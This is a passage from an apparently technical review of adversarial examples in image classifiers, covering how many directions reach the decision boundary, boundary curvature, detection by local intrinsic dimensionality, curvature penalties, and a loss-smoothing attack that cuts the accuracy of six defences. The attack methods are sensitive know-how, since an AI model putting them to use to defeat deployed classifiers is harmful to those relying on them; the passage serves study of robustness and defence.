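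Of the 44.28 directions they found on the fully connected network, 24.87 also fooled a second, deeper network, so they estimate that transferable examples span about 25 dimensions. Random mixtures of directions fooled the second network 89% of the time. For a pair of convolutional networks, a type designed for images, they found only 15.18 directions on the first network, of which 2.24 transferred. For Android malware detectors, whose inputs are 1,000 yes-or-no features, they found an average of 42 separate groups of at most ten features that could each change the verdict, and 22 of these groups transferred.

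The two networks must have learned similar boundaries for so many directions to transfer, because two random 44-dimensional subspaces of a 784-dimensional space normally share just one point, the unchanged image. Tramèr and colleagues measured how close the boundaries were. In the adversarial direction, the first network's boundary was on average 1.64 from the image and 0.32 from the second network's boundary. When the second network had undergone adversarial training, the gap between the boundaries grew to 0.63, still small enough for an attack of length 5 to cross both.

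The number of directions matters even when the models' boundaries are similar. An attacker with 44 independent directions has many chances to find one that transfers, and if a defence moves the boundary in only a few of them, the attacker can still use the others.

Two vulnerable classifiers need not share any adversarial directions, though. Tramèr and colleagues trained a linear and a quadratic classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and over 60% of attacks transferred between them. They then added a pattern to two central pixels that only the quadratic classifier could use. Both classifiers were still easy to fool, but attacks on one no longer worked on the other.

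### Searching for the closest directions one at a time

Paiton and colleagues use a *greedy* search, which makes the best choice available at each step without planning ahead. It first finds the shortest change that makes the network misclassify the image. It then finds the shortest such change at right angles to the first, then the shortest at right angles to both, and so on up to 50 directions. The search keeps pixel values within their limits, so they don't need clipping afterwards.

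They ran this on 100 CIFAR-10 test images, ten from each class, that both an ordinary network and an adversarially trained one classified correctly. They report accuracy for each direction and length of change. Dividing by the accuracy on unchanged images gives the number of images, out of 100, for which the boundary lies within that length:

| Length of change | Ordinary: 1st direction | 2nd | 5th | 10th | Adversarially trained: 1st direction | 2nd | 5th | 10th |
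|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 46 | 34 | 17 | 12 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 98 | 95 | 92 | 89 | 12 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 28 | 7 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 60 | 40 | 28 | 19 |
| 2 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 97 | 94 | 85 | 81 |

In the ordinary network, the tenth direction is almost as useful to an attacker as the first. A change of length 0.25 reaches the boundary along the first direction for 98 images and along the tenth for 89. Adversarial training moves the boundary farther from the input in all of these directions and leaves fewer of them close. In the adversarially trained network, a change of length 1 reaches the boundary along the first direction for 60 images and along the tenth for 19.

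The search found all 50 directions for every CIFAR-10 image. The changes grew longer slowly. They became visible only beyond the fiftieth direction in the ordinary network, compared with about the twentieth in the adversarially trained one. A much larger pair of networks gave similar results. Paiton and colleagues stopped at 50 directions, 1.6% of the 3,072 available, to save computing time, so their result gives a minimum number of close directions but no maximum.

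On an ordinary MNIST network, by contrast, a change of length 2 reached the boundary for about 98% of images along the first direction, 81% along the second, 51% along the third and 15% along the fifth. For more than 95% of the images, the search found fewer than 30 directions. Paiton and colleagues think this is partly because most MNIST pixels are close to pure black or white, which leaves little room to change them. The number of close directions therefore depends on the data as well as the network.

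### The space between the directions

Paiton and colleagues tested whether the boundary is also close between the 50 separate directions that reach it. They drew 100 random mixtures of the directions in each subspace, using both positive and negative weights, and searched for the boundary along each mixture. The average distance to the boundary rose smoothly as they added dimensions, and most of the rise came with the first few. They conclude that the boundary stays close throughout a large, continuous subspace.

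Slow growth in the distance to the boundary is weak evidence for this, because the typical distance to a flat boundary also grows slowly, as the square root of the subspace's dimension. Paiton and colleagues leave out any direction whose boundary point lies outside the allowed pixel range. In some subspaces, this removes up to 60% of the sample for the ordinary network and up to 40% for the adversarially trained one. Some of the excluded directions may lead away from the boundary, while others may be excluded only because they push a fully black or white pixel out of range.

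The variation in distance between directions is a better test. For one image, Paiton and colleagues repeated the sampling ten times in the full 50-dimensional subspace. The mean distance was 0.0933, with a standard deviation of 0.0007 between repeats. The mean of 100 values varies about a tenth as much as the values themselves, so the distances in single directions must have varied by only about 0.007, or 8% of the mean. If the boundary were flat, they would vary far more, with an upper quartile 3.6 times the lower quartile. For this image, the boundary seems to curve around the input at a nearly constant distance, at least in the directions that were counted.

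Few images can be surrounded so closely, or ordinary noise would cause many more errors. Gaussian noise of scale σ has a length of about 7σ within any 50-dimensional subspace, or 0.35 at σ = 0.05. Ford and colleagues measured a 1.7% error rate at that scale around one CIFAR-10 image. The boundary therefore can't be within 0.35 of that image in every direction of a 50-dimensional subspace, unless noise outside the subspace happens to increase the distance to the boundary. The same image has an error only 0.12 away, so the boundary can be close to an image in some directions without enclosing it.

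### What the further directions show

With two classes and a flat boundary, a greedy search finds one direction, the normal, and then stops because every direction at right angles to the normal runs parallel to the boundary. The search misses the k² directions of Tramèr and colleagues because each of them contains only part of the normal.

With ten classes, the predicted class has a boundary with each of the other nine. If all nine boundaries are flat, a greedy search can find up to nine adversarial directions. Any remaining direction is perpendicular to all nine normals, so moving along it doesn't change any logit gap. Paiton and colleagues found 50 directions for every CIFAR-10 image. Flat boundaries can account for at most nine of these, so the rest must come from curvature, unless the search was imprecise.

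An imprecise search could find extra directions even if the boundary is flat. If the first direction is 30° away from the normal, it crosses the boundary at a distance only 15% longer than the shortest possible, d. A second direction, orthogonal to the first, could then be 60° from the normal and cross at 2d. This explanation becomes less plausible as the number of directions grows. If ten orthogonal directions all reach the same flat boundary within 0.25, then d can be at most 0.25/√10, or 0.079. Yet for at least 43 of the 100 images, the tenth direction reached the boundary within 0.25 and the first did not reach it within 0.1. If the boundary were flat, the search would have to overestimate the shortest distance by more than a quarter on all of these images. That is possible for a weak attack, but less likely for a search designed to find the shortest change. Curvature is the better explanation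 for most of the 50 directions, and Paiton and colleagues also measured it separately.

Adversarial directions can lead to several different wrong classes. For each class of image, Paiton and colleagues recorded which wrong classes the 50 directions led to and computed the *entropy* of that distribution. Entropy is zero if every direction leads to the same class, and it rises as the directions spread more evenly over several. In the ordinary network it ranged from 1.01 for cars to 1.79 for lorries. Depending on the base of the logarithm, 1.01 corresponds to an even split among about two or three classes, and 1.79 to an even split among about three to six. These figures combine ten images per class, so some of the variety may come from differences between images rather than between directions around the same image.

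Adversarial training raised the entropy for eight of the ten classes, for example from 1.41 to 1.98 for deer, and lowered it for birds and ships. It also usually increased the number of different classes near a single image. But in the larger pair of networks it raised the entropy for only six of the ten classes, so with ten images per class the effect may be weak.

Tramèr and colleagues found a single direction on MNIST, which is consistent with these results because their search used only the gradient and curvature of the loss at the image. It could miss a boundary that bends farther out or belongs to another class, whereas Paiton and colleagues searched for the boundary directly.

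### Attackers confined to a subspace

An attacker may be unable to change every value of an input, for example if they control only one of several sensors that feed into a classifier. Godfrey and colleagues measured how much this limit helps the defender. For each image, they chose a random subspace of a given dimension, ran projected gradient descent inside it and recorded whether the network misclassified the result. They used one network each for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

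They found that an attack's success rate depends on the budget and the dimension through a single number,

budget × (dim V / n)^(1/q),

where dim V is the dimension of the subspace. The exponent depends on how we measure the change. For the Euclidean norm, q is 2, which gives the same square-root law as for distances in a random subspace. For the maximum norm, q is 1.

Suppose an attacker can change only 307 of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image, about a tenth. With the Euclidean norm, this restriction multiplies the attacker's effective budget by (1/10)^(1/2), or 0.32, so a budget of 0.5 is equivalent to 0.16 with full access. To match an unrestricted attack with a budget of 0.5, the restricted attacker needs 1.58. With the maximum norm, the factor is 1/10, so matching an unrestricted attack of 8/255 requires 80/255, almost a third of a pixel's full range.

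Confining the change to V hinders the attacker more under the maximum norm, for two reasons. Changing fewer values by the same amount each shortens the whole change, multiplying its length by √(dim V / n). The change also points less directly at the boundary, which reduces its progress in that direction by the same factor again.

Godfrey and colleagues derive the rule from a linear classifier with two classes. Under the maximum norm, the largest possible drop in the logit gap is the budget times the sum of the absolute weights on the input values the attacker can change. If the attacker can change only a random tenth of the values, that sum is, on average, a tenth of the sum over all of them. Under the Euclidean norm, the largest possible drop is the budget times the square root of the sum of the squared weights on the values the attacker can change.

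When they plotted success against the combined number, the curves for different subspace dimensions almost coincided. Success fell substantially only when the attacker had less than about 10% of the dimensions. (They count every misclassified image as a success, including those the network got wrong before the attack, so on ImageNet the rate starts at about 27%.)

The rule works less well when the budget limits the sum of the absolute changes. An attacker of a linear classifier would then use the whole budget on the single value with the largest weight. The attack's success therefore depends on whether the subspace includes a value with a very large weight, which no average over the available values can show.

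### Chosen and random subspaces

Godfrey and colleagues tested only random subspaces, and they note that an attacker could probably do better by choosing the subspace. Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert (2023), in *Origins of Low-Dimensional Adversarial Perturbations*, bound the *fooling rate* for both random and chosen subspaces when there are two classes. The fooling rate is the share of inputs in one predicted class that an attacker can move into the other with a change that lies in the subspace and stays within the budget.

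The bounds depend on each input's *margin*, which is the logit gap divided by the length of its gradient, and on the subspace's *alignment*, written α. To find α, we scale the gradient to length 1, project it onto the subspace, and measure the length of the projection. α is 1 when the subspace contains the gradient and 0 when the two are at right angles. For a linear classifier, an input changes class if its margin is at most α times the budget.

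Dohmatob and colleagues prove a lower bound on the fooling rate for curved boundaries. To get it, they replace α in this calculation with a smaller number, then subtract from the result the share of inputs where the alignment is poor or the gradient is weak. If the gradient changes by at most θ within the attack's reach and is usually at least β long, the smaller number is α − θ/β. If they assume only a limit on how fast the gradient can change, it is α/2, and the bound holds only for budgets below a certain size. For convex score functions, they also prove that the fooling rate is at most the share of inputs whose margin is no more than α times the budget, where α is now the highest alignment at any input.

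A random subspace has an α of about √(dim V / n). Suppose inputs have 10,000 values, each drawn from the standard normal distribution, so a typical input has length 100, and a flat boundary runs through the centre. A random 100-dimensional subspace then has an α of about 0.1. With a budget of 10, an attacker restricted to this subspace can change the class of any input within 1 of the boundary, which is 68% of inputs. An attacker who can use every dimension needs a budget of only 1 to do the same.

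Attackers can get a much higher α by using gradients to choose the subspace. They compute the gradient's direction at many inputs and take the top eigenvectors of the covariance matrix of these directions, which are the few directions along which they vary most. If the subspace contains half of the gradients' squared length on average, α is about 0.71 for a typical input, and a flat boundary is 1.4d away within the subspace, compared with 10d in a random 1% of the dimensions. For a linear classifier with two classes, the gradient is the same everywhere, so a subspace containing only the gradient's direction has an α of 1.

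Dohmatob and colleagues computed the gradient directions of two-class MNIST classifiers for 1,000 images, then attacked a separate set of images using only the top eigenvector. One eigenvalue was much larger than the others, which means that many images shared a direction in which the decision boundary was close. The fooling rate rose quickly with the perturbation budget. A small random subspace would not reveal this direction, so a test with random subspaces can make a network look safer than it is against an attacker who has seen its gradients.

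But random subspaces can be enough for an attacker when d is very small. Dohmatob and colleagues cite an attack called SimBA that changed as few as 1,665 randomly chosen values out of the roughly 150,000 in an ImageNet picture, and succeeded over 98.6% of the time. By the square-root law, restricting the attack to 1,665 values makes the necessary change about 9.5 times longer.

The proofs apply just to networks whose weights are random or have moved only slightly from their random starting values. In experiments, the bounds also held for trained networks, including an adversarially trained MNIST network and a larger CIFAR-10 network, but the actual fooling rates were often well above the bounds.

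### Local intrinsic dimensionality

LID describes the data around a point and does not involve the decision boundary. *Local Intrinsic Dimensionality Signals Adversarial Perturbations* (2021) defines the *intrinsic dimensionality* of a dataset as the smallest number of variables needed to describe it. Points along a curve have an intrinsic dimensionality of 1, even if the curve lies in a space with thousands of axes.

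To estimate this near a single point, we can count how many other data points lie within a certain radius and then enlarge the radius. Doubling it roughly doubles the count on a curve and quadruples it on a surface. If the count grows as the radius to the power m, the local dimension is m. The usual estimator uses the distances r₁, r₂ and so on from the point to its nearest neighbours, with r_max as the largest of them:

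LID ≈ −1 ÷ (average of ln(rᵢ / r_max)).

The estimate is higher when the neighbours are at similar distances. For five neighbours at distances 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, it is 1.5. For five at 3, 3.5, 4, 4.5 and 5, it is 4.2.

Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, proposed using LID to tell adversarial examples from ordinary inputs. Their method measures distances between inputs using the network's hidden layers, the intermediate values it computes between the input and the scores. In their illustration, an ordinary example had an estimated LID of 1.53 and an adversarial one had 4.36. They found that a small batch of training data provides enough neighbours for a useful estimate, so the method needs little computation.

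LID might rise because an attack moves an input away from ordinary data. If those data lie along a curve, the distance from the moved point to every neighbour includes the step off the curve, so the distances become more alike and the estimate goes up. A large random change would have the same effect whether or not it crossed a decision boundary. A high LID is therefore a sign that an input is unusual, but it doesn't measure how many directions lead to an error, so an estimate of 4.36 can't be compared with the 25 or 50 orthogonal directions found by the other methods.

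Lu, Chen and Yu (2018), in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality for Characterizing the Subspaces*, tested LID on MNIST and CIFAR-10 under two conditions that the earlier work had left out. First, they varied the network's confidence in its wrong answer, which an attacker can control by pushing an input farther past the boundary. Second, they used adversarial examples made on a different network. They report limitations in both cases and found LID ineffective on the transferred examples. The attacks with varied confidence were *oblivious*, meaning the attacker did not know about the detector, so an adaptive attack could be even harder for LID to detect.

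## How the boundary and the loss surface curve

Paiton and colleagues found dozens of directions around CIFAR-10 images in which the decision boundary is close, which is hard to explain unless the boundary bends. Curvature also limits how far from an input its gradient reliably predicts the loss. Researchers have measured curvature both on the boundary and on the loss surface around an input.

### Two loss surfaces

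For adversarial examples, the relevant loss surface is the loss as a function of the input, with the weights held fixed. Most writing on neural networks uses "loss surface" to mean the loss as a function of the weights, with the data held fixed. A popular hypothesis about that surface is that a network does better on new data if its training ends in a wide, flat valley.

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Interpreting Adversarial Robustness*, plotted the loss over the weights and over the inputs for two networks of the same design. Both classified about 90% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, but only one had undergone adversarial training. Attacks with a maximum-norm budget of 8/255 reduced that network's accuracy to 44.71% and the ordinary network's to 0.0%. The plots over the weights showed a wide, flat valley for both networks, with no obvious difference. In the plots over the inputs, the image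 was at the bottom of a narrow, steep pit for the ordinary network and a much broader, flatter one for the adversarially trained network.

This comparison covers only one pair of networks and was made by eye. Still, one network with a flat valley over its weights and no accuracy under attack is enough to show that this flatness does not guarantee robustness.

### Slope and curvature

Close to an input x, a quadratic formula approximates the loss ℓ after a small change δ:

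ℓ(x + δ) ≈ ℓ(x) + gᵀδ + ½ δᵀHδ.

Here g is the input gradient, and gᵀδ is the sum of each slope in g multiplied by the change in the corresponding input value. H is the *Hessian*, a table of how fast each slope changes as each input value changes. For a CIFAR-10 image, it has 3,072 × 3,072 entries, or about 9.4 million.

Along a single direction, the formula is a quadratic. Suppose the loss has a slope of 2 at the input, and the slope grows by 10 per unit of distance. At a distance of 0.1, the gradient term adds 0.2 to the loss and the Hessian term adds 0.05. At 0.5, they add 1.0 and 1.25. The Hessian term grows with the square of the distance, so the gradient alone describes the surface well only near the input.

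Upward curvature also brings errors closer to the input. If the loss has to rise by 1 before the class changes, the change happens at a distance of 0.5 when the slope is a constant 2. With the added curvature it happens at 0.29, although the gradient at the input is the same.

Yu and colleagues propose using the average size of the gradient's entries and of the Hessian's eigenvalues, which are the curvatures along the Hessian's own axes, as an indicator of robustness. They applied the formula to the logit gap instead of the loss and compared two MNIST networks on 100 images. The absolute values of the gradient's entries added up to about 500 for the ordinary network and about 50 for the adversarially trained one. The same measure for the Hessian fell from 1.26 to 0.53, and the share of eigenvalues that were practically zero rose from 65.6% to 97.1%.

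The indicator depends on the scale of the logits, which can change without moving the boundary. A network can therefore score better just because its logits are smaller, so a fair comparison requires dividing the indicator by the logit gap.

### How a decision boundary bends

The curvature of the boundary itself does not depend on the scale of the logits. Pick a point on the boundary and a direction v that runs along the surface there. A flat cut through the surface, containing both v and the normal, shows the boundary as a curve. If R is the radius of the circle that fits this curve best at the chosen point, the curvature in direction v is 1/R. For a v of length 1 it equals, apart from its sign,

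κ = vᵀHv ÷ (length of the gradient),

where H and the gradient now belong to the logit gap. We can check this on a circle of radius r, which is a level line of the function x₁² + x₂². The gradient there has length 2r and the second derivative is 2 in every direction, so κ is 1/r, as it should be. Multiplying the logits by ten changes the top and bottom of the fraction equally.

A boundary in n dimensions has n − 1 independent directions along its surface, and the *shape operator* describes how the boundary bends along all of them. For a small step along the boundary, it gives how much the normal tilts and in which direction. On a flat surface, the normal does not tilt. On a ball of radius R, a step of length s tilts it by s/R, in line with the step. On less regular surfaces, the tilt is in line with the step only for certain directions, the *principal directions*, and the rates of tilt along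 these are the *principal curvatures*. A CIFAR-10 boundary has 3,071 principal curvatures at each point, and their average is the *mean curvature*.

Paiton and colleagues count curvature as positive where the boundary bends towards the input and negative where it bends away. To see how curvature affects distance, suppose that in two dimensions the nearest boundary point is at distance 1 from the input, and the boundary is either a straight line or an arc of radius 2. The table gives the distance to the boundary at various angles from the direction of the nearest point.

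| Angle from the nearest direction | Bends towards the input (κ = 0.5) | Flat (κ = 0) | Bends away (κ = −0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 30° | 1.07 | 1.15 | 1.28 |
| 45° | 1.16 | 1.41 | never |
| 60° | 1.30 | 2.00 | never |
| 90° | 1.73 | never | never |

If the boundary bends towards the input, even the direction at right angles to the shortest path reaches it. If the arc's radius were 1, the same as the distance, the arc would be centred on the input and the boundary would be equally close in every direction. The boundary can't bend towards the input more tightly than this at its nearest point, because it would then come closer somewhere to the side. Its curvature towards the input at that point is therefore at most 1/d, where d is the distance from the input to the boundary.

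### Flat in most directions, curved in a few

In *Classification regions of deep neural networks* (2017), Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured the principal curvatures of the decision boundary for two small convolutional networks, LeNet and NiN. For each of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, they searched for the nearest boundary point and computed the curvatures there. The large majority were close to zero. The boundary bent noticeably in only a few directions, some towards one side and some towards the other.

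The curved directions were largely the same for different images. Fawzi and colleagues collected the most curved directions at 100 training images and extracted the ones these images had in common. At other images, the LeNet boundary was again much more curved along these shared directions than along random ones. The most curved shared directions looked like small patches of stripes, similar to edge-detection filters.

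They then took the first 200 shared directions as a subspace and added noise to the images. Noise inside the subspace changed LeNet's answers far more often than equally large noise at right angles to it. Adversarial changes also lay disproportionately in the subspace. The projection of a random change onto it is 0.25 times the change's full length, as the square-root law predicts for 200 directions out of 3,072. For adversarial changes, the projection was 0.64 times the full length on LeNet and 0.60 times on NiN. The subspace therefore contained 41% of the adversarial change's squared length on LeNet and 36% on NiN, though it made up only 6.5% of the directions.

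The shortest adversarial change follows the normal, and the curvatures describe directions at right angles to it, so this overlap is not true by definition. The shape operator may explain it, because it describes how the normal tilts in the curved directions as one moves along the boundary. If different images have their nearest points on different parts of one curved boundary, their adversarial directions will differ mainly along the directions in which that boundary curves. That would also fit Dohmatob and colleagues' finding that a few directions account for much of the variation in gradients between images.

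The difference between two randomly chosen images had a projection of only about 0.1, less than that of random noise. Moving from one photograph to another therefore mostly avoids the sensitive directions. Fawzi and colleagues connect this with their finding on ImageNet that when a network put two photographs in the same class, about 80% of random blends of the two stayed in that class.

### Corrected formulas and later measurements

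Paiton and colleagues checked earlier curvature formulas on spheres, where every principal curvature should be 1/r, and found large errors, some more serious than others. One formula, which they trace to work by Poole and colleagues, was off by an average of exactly 1/(r × n) in all nine tests. Getting n − 1 correct values and one unwanted zero, for the direction along the normal, would produce the same average error, so discarding the zero gives the right curvatures.

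The other formula, from Moosavi-Dezfooli's doctoral thesis, is wrong as printed. It is meant to remove the component along the normal, but it uses the gradient without scaling it to length 1. On a ten-dimensional sphere of radius 10, where the true curvature is 0.1, the formula's average error was about 150,000. Fawzi and colleagues print the same unscaled expression. Their results would be unreliable if their program used it as printed, but Paiton and colleagues acknowledge that earlier work may have computed the right values for its own cases.

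Their own measurements support the main finding of 2017. They used two ResNet-50 networks, one ordinary and one adversarially trained, and examined ten adversarial directions for each of 50 CIFAR-10 images. Both networks had a smooth activation function, which is the nonlinear step after each layer. The more common ReLU would have made the boundary a patchwork of flat pieces, with zero curvature on each piece and undefined curvature at the creases where they join.

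Every boundary point examined had both positive and negative principal curvatures. The boundary was more curved within subspaces of adversarial directions than within random subspaces, which agrees with the earlier link between curvature and sensitivity. It was also more curved between an image and its adversarial examples than between two ordinary test images. Measuring curvature only along random directions, or only at the boundary between real images, would therefore underestimate it where adversarial perturbations cross the boundary.

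Adversarial training flattened the boundary in both random and adversarial subspaces, but less in the random ones. How a network was trained mattered more to the curvature than its design or accuracy. Two much larger networks gave similar profiles, although the computation required limited that check to ten images and eight directions each. MNIST boundaries were less curved overall.

### Which way the boundary bends

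Fawzi and colleagues describe the curvature near ordinary images as negative on average, but label it positive in one of their tables. The sign depends on the order in which the two logits are subtracted. Their detection algorithm subtracts the predicted class's logit from the rival's, so a negative value means that the boundary bends away from the image. Under this convention, their result agrees with that of Paiton and colleagues, who found that ordinarily trained networks tend to have negative mean curvature near their inputs.

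An adversarial example just across the boundary is on the other side of the same bend, so the boundary bends towards it. Fawzi and colleagues used this to build a detector that estimates the average curvature from random directions and checks its sign. On the two CIFAR-10 networks, the sign was right for 94% to 97% of ordinary images and 93% to 96% of adversarial ones. On GoogLeNet, an ImageNet network, the detector was more than 95% accurate with the best threshold, and it recovered the original label of 92% of the adversarial images.

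These adversarial examples came from DeepFool, which stops just after crossing the boundary. Detection got worse when the researchers made the same perturbations two and five times as long. An attacker can easily do the same, and the researchers did not design an attack against the detector in this experiment.

A boundary that bends away from the input could still be close in the many directions described in the previous section, because curvature describes only the immediate surroundings of one point. In the two-dimensional example, such a boundary was already out of reach at 45°, but several broad bulges could approach an image from different sides. Each would curve away from the image around its tip, so the boundary would have negative mean curvature at each of the nearest points. Rival classes could account for some of the bulges. Some of the cross-sections that Paiton and colleagues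 drew show the boundary receding between two close directions, though in most cross-sections the distance changes smoothly. They measured curvature only at separate points, so the shape in between remains partly a guess.

### Training for a flatter surface

If steep slopes and strong curvature bring errors closer, training could penalise both directly. Yu and colleagues added a penalty on the length of the logit gap's gradient. On CIFAR-10, the penalised network kept 53.7% accuracy under an attack with a budget of 3/255, compared with 0.6% for an ordinary network and 62.9% for an adversarially trained one. At 9/255, accuracy fell to 20.1% for the penalised network and 40.7% for the adversarially trained one. They explain that a gradient penalty works only as far out as the linear approximation holds. Their attacks took just ten steps, so stronger ones might lower all of these figures. They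 also wanted to penalise the Hessian but saw no efficient way to do so.

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, found a way around the full Hessian. They compare the gradient at the input with the gradient a short step away, and add the squared difference to the training loss:

penalty = ‖∇ℓ(x + hz) − ∇ℓ(x)‖².

Here ∇ℓ is the input gradient, z is a direction in which the loss rises steeply, and h is the length of the step. On a flat surface the two gradients are equal and the penalty is zero. Otherwise their difference is roughly h times the Hessian applied to z. The penalty therefore measures curvature along z and requires computing only one extra gradient.

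Adversarially trained networks were found to have much less curved loss surfaces than ordinary networks, but it was unclear whether the low curvature caused their robustness or only accompanied it. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues then lowered the curvature without using adversarial examples and reported robustness on a par with adversarial training. This is good evidence that low curvature contributes to robustness.

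*Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (2019) penalises departures from linearity across the whole region open to the attacker. Its training loss for each image is

ℓ(x) + λγ + μ|δᵀ∇ℓ(x)|, with γ = |ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x) − δᵀ∇ℓ(x)|.

The change δ is the one within the budget that makes the linear approximation least accurate, γ is the size of the error there, and λ and μ set the strength of the two penalties. In the earlier example with slope 2 and curvature 10, the slope term is 1.0 and γ is 1.25 at a distance of 0.5. No attack can raise the loss by more than the largest possible slope term plus the largest γ, so keeping both small keeps the loss under attack small. Finding δ requires an inner search, as in adversarial training, but with far fewer steps. The method reached 47% accuracy on ImageNet under attacks with a budget of 4/255, a record at the time.

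Neither method replaced adversarial training as the standard defence. Later researchers mostly built the same idea into other parts of a network or its training. *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) adds a penalty on the same linearity error to adversarial training to prevent *catastrophic overfitting*, in which a network trained on one-step attacks suddenly loses its resistance to multi-step attacks. *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) changes the activation function instead. Adversarially trained networks often become less robust on new images as training continues, and activation functions with low curvature largely prevented this.

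*Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) replaces estimates of curvature at training images with a proven upper limit for every possible input. If no layer can increase the distance between two inputs, the limit for the whole network is the sum of the limits for its layers, which takes little enough computation to penalise during training. The limit can also certify a distance within which no attack can reach the boundary. For example, if the logit gap is 1.8 and its gradient has length 5, a flat boundary would be 0.36 away. If the gradient can change by at most 10 per unit of distance, the gap cannot reach zero within 0.28.

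### Drawing a slice

Nobody can plot a surface over 3,072 inputs, so published pictures show a two-dimensional slice. One chooses two directions, α and β, and computes

V(i, j) = ℓ(x + iα + jβ)

on a grid of values for i and j. The original image is at the centre, and the height of the plot at each grid point is the loss of the image altered by i steps in one direction and j steps in the other.

The choice of directions largely determines what the plot shows. On CIFAR-10, a random direction typically has only 1/55 of its length along the normal to the boundary. If a slice extends to changes of 8/255 per value, its edge is up to 1.74 from the image, but only about 0.03 of that is towards the boundary. For a network whose boundary is 0.1 away, the plot would look nearly flat, even though an attacker could cross the boundary with a change of less than a tenth of the slice's width.

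Yu and colleagues drew slices of both kinds through the same network. Along random directions, the boundary was far from the image. When one axis followed an attack direction, the contour lines were tightly packed and the boundary was within one 8-bit step per pixel. This held for three attacks with different objectives. Some of their other random slices were uneven close to the image, so a random slice can reveal a weakness, although a flat one does not rule out a weakness.

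The shape of the plotted surface also depends on the quantity on the vertical axis. Cross-entropy loss hardly changes once a network is confident in the correct class. With ten classes, if the nine wrong ones have equal logits, raising the gap between the correct logit and the others from 0 to 3 lowers the loss from 2.30 to 0.37, but raising it from 5 to 8 lowers the loss by less than 0.06. Large parts of a loss plot are therefore nearly flat, and the plot doesn't mark where the class changes. Yu and colleagues instead plot the logit gap, which falls steadily as an attack advances and is zero exactly on the boundary.

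### Surfaces that hide the boundary

*Gradient masking* is any effect that makes the input gradient useless to an attacker without making the network more robust. For example, multiplying all the scores of the linear classifier from the first section by ten leaves the nearest boundary 0.26 away. But the loss at the input drops from 0.21 to about 0.000000015, and its gradient shrinks to less than a millionth of its original length. A slice of the loss around the input is now flat, and an attack that relies on the size of this gradient may stall. A slice of the logit gap would still show the boundary.

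Masking can also make a surface rugged, so that the gradient at a single point is a poor guide to where the loss rises over a longer distance. In *Attacking Adversarial Defences by Smoothing the Loss Landscape*, Eustratiadis, Gouk and colleagues (2022) examined six defences whose loss surfaces were full of small bumps or jumps. Four add random noise inside the network. The other two involve no randomness: Anti-Adversaries and k-Winners-Take-All, the defence from the first section that keeps only the largest values in each layer.

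Their attack smooths the loss surface at each step. It makes 16 noisy copies of the current image, computes the gradient at each and moves in the average direction. Small bumps in the surface push the gradients in different directions, so their effects largely cancel in the average, while the broader slope remains. The table shows the accuracy of the six defences on CIFAR-10 under 100-step attacks with a budget of 8/255.

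| Defence | Uses randomness | Standard attack | Attack with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parametric Noise Injection | yes | 31.4% | 13.7% |
| Learn2Perturb | yes | 20.5% | 18.2% |
| Simple and Effective SNN | yes | 13.9% | 12.5% |
| Weight-Covariance Alignment | yes | 58.6% | 37.6% |
| Anti-Adversaries | no | 43.6% | 25.9% |
| k-Winners-Take-All | no | 48.2% | 30.7% |

The networks are the same in both columns, so the lost accuracy was never real robustness. The remaining accuracy may also overstate robustness, since an even better attack could lower it.

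Against defences that use randomness, attackers could already use another kind of averaging, over many runs of the same image. This removes the randomness at one point but gives no information about the surface nearby. Under ten-step attacks on Parametric Noise Injection, accuracy was 50.6% with no averaging, 49.1% with repeated runs, 48.7% with smoothing and 34.8% with both. Someone who tried only one of the two methods would have concluded that the defence was sound.

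Eustratiadis and colleagues also plotted the loss surfaces of nine top-ranked CIFAR-10 defences on RobustBench, and all nine were smooth. A rugged surface is therefore a good reason to distrust a claim of robustness, but a smooth one is weaker evidence for it, because an undefended network in the same paper also had a smooth surface. Robust and vulnerable networks differ in how far the loss rises within the budget, so two plots are comparable only if they have the same vertical scale.

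### Flatness of a different loss

A network's loss surface can be flat for one kind of loss and steep for another. *Are Classification Robustness and Explanation Robustness Really Strongly Correlated?* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2024) studies *saliency maps*, which mark the parts of an image that most influenced a network's answer. An attacker can alter an image so that its map resembles another image's map while the predicted class stays the same. The *explanation loss* is the difference that remains between the two maps, and a high value after the attack means the map was hard to manipulate.

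They added a term to adversarial training that penalises or rewards changes in the map under random noise, which makes the explanation loss flatter or steeper, respectively. The table gives their results for a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, with the explanation loss in units of 10⁻⁷.

| Training | Accuracy under attack | Explanation loss before the attack | After the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
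| Adversarial training alone | 35.11% | 16.9 | 6.9 |
| With a flatter explanation loss | 35.25% | 3.6 | 1.3 |
| With a steeper explanation loss | 34.86% | 19.0 | 7.6 |

Accuracy under attack barely changed while the explanation loss changed more than fivefold, and most other combinations of network and dataset showed the same pattern. The exceptions were mainly on Fashion MNIST. The small network's reported accuracy on that dataset was higher under attack than on clean images. Those figures are best disregarded, because an attacker can always leave an image unchanged, so attacks should not raise accuracy.

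Chen and colleagues conclude that flattening the explanation loss makes explanations less robust, but their table supports this less clearly. The attack removed 59% of the initial loss in the ordinary case, 64% in the flattened one and 60% in the steeper one, so its relative success was almost the same. As they point out, most of the difference in loss between the cases existed before the attack began. Training that stops explanation maps from reacting to noise may make all maps more alike, which would put each map closer to the attacker's target from the start.

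Their plots of the explanation loss follow only random Gaussian directions. The surfaces looked equally flat for networks with different levels of robustness, but the plots don't show whether this also holds along the directions an attacker would choose.

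## Why the boundary lies so close to ordinary inputs

In an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, nearly half the test images lie within 0.1 of a decision boundary, although a person would need a far larger change to mistake a lorry for a frog. The boundary's curvature does not explain why training puts it so close to the images. Researchers have attributed this to the networks, the training data and high-dimensional space, and they still disagree.

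### Isolated pockets

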